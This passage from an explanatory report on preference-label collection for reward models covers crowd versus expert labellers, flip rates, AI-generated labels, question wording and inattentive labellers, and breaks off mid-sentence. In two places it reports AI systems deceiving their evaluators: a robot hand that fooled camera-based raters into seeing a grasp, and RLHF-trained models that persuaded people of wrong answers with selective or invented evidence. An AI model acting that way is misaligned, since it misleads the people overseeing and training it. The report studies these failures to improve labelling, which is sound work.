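A team also cannot infer the flip rate directly from how often two people agree, because both can be wrong. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with the researchers on about 63% of comparisons. If the researchers were never wrong, the workers had a flip rate of 0.37 and each of their labels was worth about 0.07. If the researchers made as many random mistakes as the workers, both had a flip rate of about 0.25 and each label was worth about 0.26, nearly four times as much.

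Flips also affect how many labels to collect in each environment. At a flip rate of 0.25, V_label in the earlier variance formula rises from 1 to 4, and the best number of labels per environment in the budget example doubles from 100 to 200. With only 20 environments, though, the choice of labeller hardly affects the variance. Differences between environments contribute 0.002, compared with 0.0002 from 20,000 crowd labels or 0.0003 from 4,000 expert labels. Adding environments should therefore take priority over choosing who labels them.

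### Why more labels cannot repair a shared bias

Now suppose the crowd leans slightly towards careful robots compared with the people who will use them. Call the lean b, meaning the distance between the true average and the average the crowd would give with unlimited labels, after the correction for random flips. The expected squared error is

b² + 1/n_eff

In the example, this is 1/3,240, or 0.00031, for unbiased experts and b² + 0.0002 for the crowd. The two are equal when b is about 0.01, as when the crowd's labels give 55.5% and the true figure is 55%.

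A bias that small would rarely matter in practice. It cancels the crowd's advantage only because thousands of labels have already made the random error tiny. The expert dataset could not be used to detect it, since the standard error of its average is about 0.018. A larger budget makes the crowd's advantage easier to cancel, and with ten times the budget for either group, a bias of about 0.003 would be enough.

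Larger biases remain a problem however many labels are collected. As the number of labels grows, 1/n_eff shrinks towards zero but b² stays the same, so a crowd with bias b is never worth more than 1/b² unbiased, error-free labels. For a bias of 0.1, that limit is 100 labels. In the care home example, 70% of the labellers liked a fast robot. If 60% of the residents want a slow one, the bias is 0.6, and three residents picked at random would on average give a better estimate than a million of those labellers.

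Some biases differ between environments. For example, a crowd might overrate speed in kitchens and underrate it in laundries. Covering more environments will partly cancel these biases, but any bias common to all environments will remain.

Under the formula, expert labels aren't automatically better. Robotics engineers may admire an efficient movement that frightens the residents, and buying more labels from them won't remove that bias. Expert labels are a good standard for questions that experts usually get right, such as whether a grip will hold.

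### A hundred workers and thirty tasks

Yuan and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on non-experts' labels for agents' behaviour. They paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, from many professions, with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics research. The labellers mostly compared pairs of short clips, with about 2,000 comparisons per task. The 30 tasks included walking robots, mazes, a robot hand, Atari games and simulated driving.

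For each task, the labellers got a written description, rules for judging, and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, they also had to play for at least ten minutes. The researchers labelled a small validation set themselves, used it to discard crowd labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, and rewrote the task descriptions when they noticed common misunderstandings.

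To check this procedure, Yuan and colleagues had experts label 300 clips of a car turning left at a junction. Five crowd labellers then annotated 100 clips each with the description alone, with the worked examples added, and with the filter added as well. Each addition improved accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98% with all three. If the experts were always right, the flip rate was 0.02 and each label is worth 0.92 of an error-free one.

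However, the filter almost guarantees higher agreement with experts, because it removes labels from people who disagree with them. Somebody still has to pay for the discarded work. The driving rules also left little room for opinion. A car that reached the finish beat one that didn't, a car that crashed or left the road lost to one that didn't, and otherwise the faster car won. The result shows that lay people can learn to apply an expert's rules, but 98% on one driving task is little evidence of whether their own judgment would match an expert's on an open question.

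Yuan and colleagues next tested whether the labels could train good policies. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error. A reward model scored the recordings, and one of three standard algorithms (IQL, CQL or TD3BC) trained a policy on the scores. The researchers compared crowd labels with scripted labels and with the task's own hand-designed reward. They also tried two reward model designs, a simple neural network (an MLP) and a transformer, which can give some moments in a clip more weight than others.

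These are the average scores for nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert policy:

| Algorithm | Reward model | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | MLP | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | MLP | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
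| CQL | Transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | MLP | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

Crowd labels matched scripted ones in some training set-ups but did much worse in at least one. With IQL, the most reliable of the algorithms, they did as well as scripted labels. With TD3BC, they did 23 points worse or 8 points better, depending on the reward model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer reward model works better with human labels because people judge a clip by its key events, such as a stumble.

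Each score is also an average of only three runs, which sometimes differed widely. With IQL and the simple network, the scores on the robot-hand tasks were 49.3 for crowd labels and 53.5 for scripted labels, but nearly all of that gap comes from one hammering dataset, where the crowd-trained runs had a mean of 91 and a standard deviation of 62. On the mazes, the scores were 55.9 for crowd labels, 58.9 for scripted labels and 57.2 for the hand-designed reward.

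Crowd labels did better in the games and the driving tasks. The table gives game scores and, for driving, the share of successful trips:

| Task | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving: straight road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
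| Driving: left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Driving: other cars cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the difference between crowd and scripted labels is well within the variation between runs. The gains are clearer in Breakout and Qbert, although the Breakout agent still scored less than half as much as the one trained on the hand-designed reward. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, the Qbert agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Playing the game first may have helped the labellers achieve the much better result here, but the agents here also learned from recordings of a partly trained player, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

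On the left turn, the policy trained on crowd labels outperformed the one trained on a reward with eight hand-tuned terms. In one example, it waited behind a stopped car that the other policy drove into.

Crowd labels can beat scripted labels even on the score used to produce the scripted labels, because a scripted label is based only on the reward inside the clip, while a person watching Breakout can see that the ball is about to break through the wall. Yuan and colleagues say that scripted labels can stand in for expert labels. This uses "expert" loosely, since no human expert gave them, and a roboticist watching the same clips might have done better than the script or the crowd. The policy results therefore compare a crowd with a formula, and don't show whether the crowd can replace experts.

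These experiments also don't show whether crowd labels help in new environments. In the Atari experiments, each game had its own 2,000 comparisons and its own reward model, and the other experiments appear to have been set up the same way. Christiano and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation.

### Comparing crowds with human experts

A small experiment by Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, does compare lay people with human experts. A simulated agent had to find its way between the two farthest of four rooms with narrow doors. Labellers saw two positions and said which was closer to the goal. The same system learned from four different sources:

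| Labellers | Number of people | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 66 | 445 |
| Experts, mostly in computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One non-expert | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

Balsells and colleagues conclude that the agent could learn from non-experts without any loss of performance. The crowd provided only about 60% as many labels as the experts, which makes the result slightly more impressive. The researchers started with 78 workers and dropped 12 who failed their requirements, including a short control task with known answers. They paid $0.50 for 12 questions, eight of which were about the real task, so a usable label cost around six cents before counting the rejected workers. The trained annotators of *Skywork-Reward-V2* had a very different task and cost $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, which makes it at least plausible that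 expert labels cost five times as much as crowd labels.

This result may not carry over to reward models, for two reasons. First, the question was easy, since anyone who can see a floor plan can tell which of two points is nearer the exit. Second, the system was unusually tolerant of wrong labels, because it used them only to choose which places to explore from and learned how to move from its own recorded attempts. A wrong label might send the agent to a useless corner for a while, but it wouldn't teach the agent that the corner was the goal. In ordinary preference training, the policy is trained to maximise whatever the labels reward, including any mistakes.

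Balsells and colleagues also used crowds for physical robots. Forty workers gave 453 labels over eight hours while a wheeled robot learned to cross a living room, and 22 workers gave 200 labels in an hour while a robot arm learned to push a bowl. The robots started from about ten human-controlled demonstrations. Both succeeded, but the study had no expert group for comparison.

A better comparison would give the same pairs of clips to both groups, spend the same amount on each group, train one reward model per group and test both models in new environments. It would also include questions that are hard for non-experts, because the groups should differ on those.

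### Where expertise is worth its price

Expertise is worth most when lay people are close to guessing. Suppose crowd labellers flip 45% of the answers on a technical comparison and experts flip 10%. A crowd label is then worth 0.01 and an expert label 0.64, so the expert is worth paying for at up to 64 times the price. If the crowd flips only 10% and experts flip 5%, an expert label is worth only about 27% more than a crowd label. Crowd labellers can easily see that a robot has fallen over, but they are more likely to miss that a robot finished a task with a grip that will slip next time, or that a tidy-looking computer program fails on unusual inputs.

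Labelling errors do more harm when the wrong answer is the more attractive one, as with the replies containing dead links that Bai and colleagues' workers often preferred. The flip rate on such comparisons can exceed 0.5, and then every extra label makes a majority for the wrong answer more likely. An expert might catch the dead link, but so would a lay person who had the time and was told to click on it.

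Some of what people pay experts for is time, tools and clear rules. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had to check factual claims with a search engine and have an AI assistant run any code to see whether it worked. They could consult language models, including ones that specialise in mathematics or programming, but could not leave the decision to them. Each comparison also came with a description of what a good answer would need. A conscientious lay person with the same support would presumably make far fewer mistakes than one who is shown only the two replies.

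Developers of language models seem to have moved from open crowds, like Bai and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers, to the professional workforces that Lambert describes. One likely reason is that better models make subtler mistakes, which raises lay people's flip rates. But professional labellers aren't necessarily specialists. Someone who labels full time may know the guidelines by heart and still not know whether a dose of medicine is safe.

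A team can use different groups for different parts of the work. Yuan and colleagues used their own expertise to write the rules, explain the examples and check a sample, and used the crowd to label in volume. That works if the experts can put what they know into instructions. If they can't, the team could send the hard comparisons to experts and the rest to the crowd, provided it can tell which ones are hard. Disagreement among crowd labellers is an obvious signal, though it will miss cases where nearly all of them make the same mistake.

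The choice of comparisons can also matter as much as the choice of labellers. With 100 crowd labels on a hopping task, Yuan and colleagues raised the policy's score from about 43 to 63 by asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, instead of random pairs.

### Letting a model do the labelling

AI models are a third kind of labeller. A model can judge millions of comparisons for very little money, which can make 1/n_eff arbitrarily small but doesn't reduce the bias term, b². The quality of such a dataset therefore depends almost entirely on bias. A single model's mistakes are also more alike than those of a thousand people. For example, if the model favours long answers, that bias will affect the whole dataset.

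*Skywork-Reward-V2* tries to get a large volume of preference data while using people to control the bias. It gathered 40 million preference pairs for text, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and kept 26 million after curation. The human work was in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds.

In each round, people labelled some pairs under the strict rules above. The team used these "gold" labels to check the reward model. Language models produced a larger "silver" set for training. Before judging a pair, they were given similar pairs that people had already labelled. The final label combined repeated judgments from several models, so that no single model's quirks would dominate. The two replies appeared in random order, in case the models tended to favour whichever came first.

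The system then tested the reward model trained on the silver labels against the gold ones, and used the results to direct further labelling to the kinds of comparison the model got wrong or was less confident about. For every gold pair the model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. For every pair it got right with confidence p, the system fetched 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, which meant four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.

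The second stage used no people. The best reward model from the first stage, together with another trained only on human-verified labels, filtered tens of millions more pairs. The filter kept pairs where the reward model was confident in the existing label, and language models did the relabelling.

Curation seems to have mattered much more than volume, since the 12 million uncurated pairs in the earlier comparison brought almost no gain. After curation, a *Skywork-Reward-V2* model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. The smaller model started from a newer language model, which may explain some of the improvement, but one would normally expect a model about forty times smaller to score lower.

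Another weakness of public preference data, which curation may not fix, is that many reward models draw on the same source. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a popular test, 16 used the same earlier reward model as a base, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. If that source has a bias, all 16 may share it, and their agreement would not be evidence against it.

People still set the standard for the labels in this project. They decided what a good answer to each type of question needed, corrected the machine-written guidelines, gave the language models examples to follow and provided the labels that exposed the reward model's mistakes. The millions of machine labels applied those judgments to more text. If the annotators, who numbered fewer than 20, shared a blind spot, the machine labels would have reproduced it.

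### Comparisons without any new labels

*Robometer* gets its comparisons from the recordings themselves. Its dataset has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people doing tasks by hand. It includes many failed attempts, which are common in robotics and hard to score. If a robot lifts a cup and then drops it, for example, it isn't obvious how much progress it has made. It is much easier to say that dropping the cup was worse than putting it on the shelf.

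The comparisons come from three rules:

- If two recordings have the same instruction, the expert demonstration beats the failed attempt, or the one with the higher progress score beats the other.
- If two recordings have different instructions, the one that matches the instruction shown to the model wins. A perfect video of closing a drawer loses if the instruction was to pick up a banana.
- If part of a successful recording runs backwards, the forward version wins. This imitates a robot undoing its own work.

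The reward model is a pretrained vision-language model with about four billion parameters. It learns to predict the winner of each comparison and to estimate how far along a task is at each moment. Every clip has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

The tests used 976 new recordings from six scenes at three institutions. They covered six kinds of body, three of which were missing from the training data. For each task, the researchers checked whether the reward model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed ranking:

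| Training method | Kendall's tau in unseen scenes | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons added | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| The same data without the pretrained vision-language model | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Comparisons helped even when the training data contained only successes, and adding failures helped further. In the last row, a transformer with 500 million parameters and no such pretraining learned almost nothing useful about new scenes from the same million recordings. It was also smaller than the model it replaced, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of pretraining, but it suggests that variety in the dataset is of little use to a model that can't already interpret visual input.

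RoboReward, a competing reward model trained to give scores from 1 to 5, reached 0.50. When *Robometer* was trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own, it reached 0.55, so more of its lead seems to come from its larger and more varied dataset than from its training method. On one task with a physical robot, *Robometer*'s rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of further training, compared with 55% using RoboReward, which sometimes gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

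This directly tests a reward model in new scenes, which the crowd experiments did not do, and it needed no crowd. That weakens the argument that crowd labels are the way to get generalisation. But the model can learn from the three rules only whether a robot did the task and how far it got. If two robots both put the cup on the shelf, one gently and the other with a bang, both count as complete successes and neither ranks higher. The rules therefore cannot answer questions such as how much delay is acceptable for more care, which the household team wanted to answer.

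The rules can also be systematically wrong. A robot stirring a pot looks much the same when the video runs backwards, yet the third rule would mark the backward version as worse. In a separate failure-detection test on seven tasks, stirring was the only task where *Robometer* did worse than RoboReward. That could easily be a coincidence, since there were only about 14 recordings per task. But labelling mistakes of this kind are a shared bias, so adding a million recordings would add more of them.

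Human judgment still shapes the data, but earlier in the process, when people demonstrated the tasks, wrote the instructions and decided which attempts had failed. The progress scores for the RoboArena recordings came from its evaluators. The researchers also looked at ten recordings from each source to find out when the task had ended, because operators often left the camera running afterwards. The model can judge only what is visible. It cannot measure grip force directly, so it may miss a failure that a person holding the controls would have felt.

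A team that wants to measure people's preferences but have a model do most of the labelling can use a small human sample to correct the model. The model labels a very large number of comparisons, and people label a random sample of n of them. The team subtracts the model's average answer on those n from the people's average answer, then adds the difference to the model's overall average. This removes from the estimate any bias the model has relative to those people.

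How much the model helps depends on d, the share of comparisons on which its label differs from the human one. With labels of +1 and −1, the difference between the two labels is 0 when they agree and 2 or −2 when they don't, so its variance is at most 4d. The corrected average then has a variance of about 4d/n, compared with 1/n for the human labels alone. If the model disagrees with people 10% of the time, 1,000 human labels with the correction give an estimate about as precise as 2,500 without it. At 25% the model doesn't improve the estimate, and above that it makes the estimate worse.

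This calculation is for a single average, and training a reward model is more complicated. But it shows why a team should measure the disagreement between the model and people separately in each kind of environment. A model that agrees with people on 95% of comparisons in kitchens might agree on only 60% in hospital wards, where the team would be better off using the human labels alone.

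## Asking comparison questions that labellers can answer

The flip rate depends on the question as well as on the labeller. A careful person can't say which robot has the better grip on a cup if both grippers hide their cups from the camera. Two careful people can also disagree about a clip because one judges what happened in it and the other judges what seemed likely to happen next. A team can prevent many of these errors by choosing suitable clips and wording before it collects labels.

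### Which pairs to show

The simplest method, which takes almost no planning, is to draw pairs at random from recorded behaviour, but many of the labels teach the reward model little. If one robot pours the tea and the other knocks over the pot, the model can probably predict the answer already. Pairs that start from the same situation are easier to judge, because labellers don't have to allow for one robot having had a harder job. With physical robots, though, somebody has to reset the scene for every attempt.

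Random pairs can also lack information that the policy needs. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal, so that it learns to hurry. If every clip lasts three steps, adding two points to each step raises both clips' scores by six and doesn't change the prediction of which clip a labeller will prefer. But every step now earns a point, so a robot trained on those scores would avoid the goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this problem in a simple delivery game. They had to add pairs in which one clip reached the end of the game early and the other did not, because without them the usual reward model, which adds up the rewards in each clip, produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

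Software can also choose the pairs, by picking the question whose answer should be most informative for the reward model. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, with 60 questions on each of 12 simulated tasks. With scripted labels, three of the five methods did significantly better on questions they selected than on random ones. None did with Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels, which no method predicted well.

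Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd's labels mix the preferences of different people, which their methods weren't built to handle. Also, the most informative pairs for a model may be close calls, which people answer least consistently. Yuan and colleagues got a large gain from choosing pairs on one hopping task, so the method can work with human labels. A team should test it in a pilot and keep some random pairs in any case, because chosen pairs don't show how often people prefer one kind of behaviour overall.

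### How long a clip to show, and from which angle

Short clips cost less to label. At $15 an hour, paying a labeller to watch two 1.5-second clips costs just over a cent, compared with 50 cents for two one-minute clips. Short clips also make it clearer which behaviour the label is about. If a robot carries a cup well for 50 seconds and then puts it down too hard, a single answer about the whole minute doesn't show which part the labeller disliked.

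A clip can be too short to show the consequences of what happens in it. Knox and colleagues compare two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape loses points within the clips, so a reward model that adds up those points scores the speeding car higher, while most people would presumably prefer the escape. Another second of video would include the crash and remove the disagreement. Clips should therefore run until the result is visible, which might take two seconds for a walking robot and a minute for one loading a dishwasher.

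A camera view can mislead people however long they watch. OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences*, about Christiano and colleagues' method, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from a flat picture, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

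Training makes such illusions more common than they would be in random behaviour. The policy tries many positions and repeats those that the reward model scores highly, so a pose that fools people once can become the robot's standard solution. A second camera angle prevents this particular error. In simulation it takes some computing and a little more of the labeller's time, but a physical robot needs another camera. The reward model must also receive the second view, because a real grasp and a fake one may otherwise be identical in its input, and then even perfect labels can't train it to distinguish them.

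### Judging the result or the decision

Labellers also need to know what "better" means, because without a rule they can reasonably judge the same clip in at least two ways. Christiano and colleagues' contractors had a rule about the walker's joint. A rule like this takes the team some thought to write and limits the labels to what the team considers good, but it keeps labellers answering the same question.

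They may judge the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes this, and so does most later work. Or they may judge the *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

best total available from the start − (reward during the clip + best total still available from the end)

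In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used, a van moves around a grid. Each move onto ordinary road loses a point, and a coin on the square cancels that loss. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. A van six moves from its destination can score at most 45, from five moves at −1 and a final one at +50. Suppose two clips start from that position, one in which the van drives three squares the wrong way and lands on a coin, and another in which it drives three squares towards the destination.

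| | Wrong way, with a coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Best total still available | 42 | 48 |
| Sum of the two | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The clip with the coin has the higher partial return, but the clip of the van heading for its destination has the lower regret. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, partial return predicts that 73% of people will choose the coin clip, while regret predicts that 99% will choose the other.

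Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 Mechanical Turk workers who had learned the game. Regret predicted their answers better than partial return did, and reward models based on regret led to better policies.

The difference may matter even more in new environments. Suppose people choose the van that is heading for its destination, but the reward model is trained as if they were adding up rewards. To fit the label, it has to assign more reward to driving along that stretch of road than to a coin. This may do no harm on the same map, but it could send the van the wrong way on a map where the destination is somewhere else.

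Judging decisions can also reveal more than judging results. For example, an agent might choose between a safe zero and a gamble that wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 otherwise. Labellers who judge results will prefer a clip of the win to a clip of the safe choice, and the safe choice to the loss. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9 points, although the gamble is worth taking at 11 and not at 9. Labellers who judge decisions would prefer both gambling clips to the safe one when the prize is 11 points, and the safe one to both when it is 9.

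However, labellers can do this only if they know the odds. The regret account assumes that labellers can recognise the best available behaviour, and Knox and colleagues point out that this assumption holds less well where people have less expertise. A crowd that sees hundreds of unfamiliar environments will often lack that expertise. Regret also makes training harder, because the algorithm has to keep estimating the highest total reward available under each version of the reward function it considers.

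A team can avoid the choice when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, because the two accounts then always agree.

### Teaching people to judge one way

Where the accounts do differ, a team could ask people to follow the one that its algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several ways of doing this with the delivery game. They taught everyone the game's rewards, assigned people at random to a method or a control group, and counted how often their answers matched each account:

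| Method | Account | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number beside each clip | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the number beside each clip | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train people, then change the game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train people, then change the game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
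| Change only the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change only the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers worked well, but a real team can't do this because it doesn't know the true rewards. Training is more practical. Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. Each then labelled 50 pairs from a map they hadn't practised on. Both kinds of training had a statistically significant effect.

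To test whether the training would transfer, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new groups on the delivery game and then taught them a game about a spaceship, with different objects and point values. People who had learned to judge partial return kept doing so. Those who had learned to judge regret made choices that matched it no more often than the untrained control group's did. They reported more difficulty focusing, and the researchers suspect that learning a harder rule and then a second game had tired them. The control group already matched regret 73% of the time, so there was also less room to improve.

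The easiest method was to change the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking which one reflected "better decision-making" didn't move them towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, including the effect of luck, but it moved them significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The researchers had picked the wordings for the main test by voting among themselves, and a small pilot with labellers would probably be a better way to choose them.

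These results come from nine or ten people per group, except where people saw the numbers. The significance tests treated the answers as independent, although each person gave about 50, so a few unusual people could have affected the results. Labels that match the account also don't guarantee a better reward model. Training people to judge partial return in the original game produced worse reward models than no training, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the limits on what such labels can reveal. Most of the other methods improved the reward model. Regret training before the spaceship game did so even though it hadn't changed how often people's answers matched regret.

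### "Equal" and "can't tell"

"Equal" and "can't tell" should be separate options because an "equal" answer trains the reward model to score the two clips more alike, while a "can't tell" answer has no effect on the scores. If a labeller answers "equal" because they can't see whether either gripper is holding the cup, the model would learn that holding the cup and missing it are equally good.

Without an "equal" option, people have to choose between two clips or answers that they consider equally good. If they pick at random, this only adds noise. But they may well pick the faster robot or the longer answer, and the reward model will then learn to reward speed or length. The drawback of an "equal" option is that people can use it to avoid a difficult decision.

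Offering a "can't tell" option seems to lose few labels. In the training experiment, untrained people used it for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 for those who had learned regret and 3 for those who had learned partial return. It could be much more common in harder environments, and discarding those answers could leave the dataset with few labels from the environments where the model most needs them. A team should therefore record how often people use the option in each environment, although a high rate may simply mean that the camera is in the wrong place.

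For text, some teams ask labellers how much better one answer is than the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Teams often reduce these ratings to a simple preference before training, in which case the extra detail takes labellers' time without improving the reward model.

### One set of instructions for hundreds of environments

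General instructions, such as "choose the robot that did the task better, and ignore speed unless it caused a problem", take almost no work to reuse. The spaceship experiment suggests that people can carry a simple rule into a new environment. But they also had to learn what the objects in the new game were worth, which no general rule could have specified.

Even a simple game is hard to explain. In the experiment on wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the data of 33 out of 60 people because they had done badly on a quiz about the rules or had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. In the training experiment, they removed the data of 19 out of 49. Teaching people how to judge lengthened the session from about 15 minutes to about 30.

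The earlier budget covered 200 environments, with 100 labels in each at $0.25 per label. Suppose a labeller paid $15 an hour needs ten minutes to learn an environment. If five people share the environment's 100 labels, the team pays $12.50 for learning time on top of $25 for the labels. If one person does all the labelling, the learning time costs only $2.50, but the environment's labels then depend entirely on that person's tastes and misunderstandings.

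A reasonable compromise is to use one general rule for every environment and add a sentence or two about each environment's goal and most likely mistakes. Worked examples like Yuan and colleagues' are worth adding where a pilot shows that people misunderstand the task. The general rule needs the most careful testing, because any mistake in it biases the data from all 200 environments in the same way.

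### Text that looks better than it is

People may prefer a written answer because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with them, even when another answer is more accurate. Lambert says that formatting and opening words can also sway labellers. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct during training than a preference for agreement, which labelling criteria often omit.

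*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training can exploit such weaknesses. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Training on human-style feedback made the model's answers more convincing but didn't make it better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for computer programs. The model had learned, for example, to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. People judged one answer at a time, so these figures can't be converted directly into flip rates for comparisons, but the process closely resembles the robot hand case.

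Better questions can prevent some labelling biases. To keep length from influencing the labels, a team can pair answers of similar length, though it will have to discard many natural pairs. It can ask separately which answer is more accurate and which is more pleasant to read, and pay labellers for the time to check accuracy. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, so the team can also hide how long each answer took.

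To reduce the preference for agreement, one person could write the question and another could judge the answers. The judge would then have less reason to reward flattery aimed at somebody else. Lambert raises this as an open question but points out that, in practice, a conversation with several turns can't easily continue until the second person has judged the answers.

### Which misleading cues breadth removes

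Labels from many environments can correct some false lessons and strengthen others. Suppose labellers in ten kitchens compare clips of robots fetching a cup and putting it on a shelf, and the clips show two misleading cues.

One cue is that the robot's arm moves left. In the first kitchen the shelf is on the left, so when one arm moves left and the other moves right, people choose the leftward one 90% of the time. They are judging correctly, but a reward model trained only on this kitchen could learn to reward moving left. Across all ten kitchens, the shelf is on the left in five, on the right in three and straight ahead in two. If people choose the leftward arm 90% of the time when the shelf is on the left, 10% when it is on the right and 50% when it is straight ahead, they choose it 58% of the time overall.

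The other cue is that the gripper hides the cup from the camera. When neither robot is holding its cup but one gripper hides it, people choose that robot 70% of the time in every kitchen, although the correct answer is "equal".

The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into the score that a reward model would give each cue if it had nothing else to go on:

| Cue | Score after one kitchen | Score after ten kitchens | Correct score |
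|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves left | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gripper hides the cup | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The leftward cue loses most of its weight. It would lose even more if the model's input included the shelf, because moving towards the shelf predicts people's choices in every kitchen. The hidden cup keeps its full weight, and the evidence for it is stronger. With 20 such pairs per kitchen, the standard error of the 70% falls from about 10 percentage points after one kitchen to about 3 after ten, so what might have been chance in one kitchen now looks like a reliable preference.

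Training on many kitchens removes the leftward cue only because the shelf's position varies between them. If the shelf were on the left in all ten kitchens, a model would learn the same false cue as it would from one. A large model might also learn a separate rule for each kitchen, such as "left is good where the tiles are white", and have no useful rule for a new one. Wang and colleagues' reward models offer some indirect support for the argument, since they relied less on length when trained on more forum votes. But that effect came from adding labels, and no experiment seems to have tracked misleading cues while adding environments and keeping the number of labels fixed.

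To weaken the hidden-cup cue, the team has to change what labellers see. If five of the ten kitchens had a camera angle that exposed the empty gripper, labellers would split evenly in those kitchens, and the overall share would fall from 70% to 60%. Showing both angles in every kitchen would bring it to about 50%. A preference for agreeable answers is harder to weaken by adding variety, because people probably enjoy agreement as much in conversations about cooking as in those about tax. If so, adding more subjects would only give the reward model more evidence that agreement is good, unless some of the labels came from people judging somebody else's conversation.

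## Finding inattentive and automated labellers

Labellers who don't watch the clips give bad preference labels even when the question is clear. Crowd work often pays per answer, so people can earn more by clicking faster, and some now ask a chatbot to answer for them. Removing these labels is usually worth the effort, but some checks that catch inattentive or automated labellers also remove careful people with unusual opinions.

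### The traces that bad labels leave

| Behaviour | Trace | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking at random | Wrong on half the easy questions | Every preference looks weaker |
| Always choosing one side | Nearly all answers on the left, or on the right | Same as random clicking if the sides are random, otherwise a bias |
| Overusing "equal" | Ties even on easy pairs | Scores move closer together |
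| Answering before the clip ends | Answer times shorter than the clip | Bad endings go unpunished |
| Getting tired | More mistakes late in a session | Worse labels for whatever comes last |
| Copying a chatbot | Few mistakes, and answers unusually like other workers' | The chatbot's biases enter the data |

Some inattentive labelling is easy to prevent. A labelling page can keep its buttons inactive until both clips have played, so that nobody judges a driving clip before seeing a crash in its last second. *GameLabel-10K* (Zhou, 2024) suggests a timer for a similar reason. In that project, players of a mobile strategy game earned in-game currency by choosing which of two images better matched a written prompt, and many probably didn't read the prompt closely.

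If every labeller does kitchens first and hospital wards last, the mistakes they make from tiredness will fall on the wards. Giving each labeller the environments in a different order spreads those mistakes evenly.

Ties are harder to handle. Zhou dropped the "equal" option after finding that some players chose it even when one image was clearly better. Forcing a choice also causes errors, so a team could instead keep the option and track how often each worker uses it on easy pairs.

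### What random clicks cost

Suppose 20% of labels are random clicks and the rest have a flip rate of 0.10. Half of the random clicks are wrong, so the overall flip rate is

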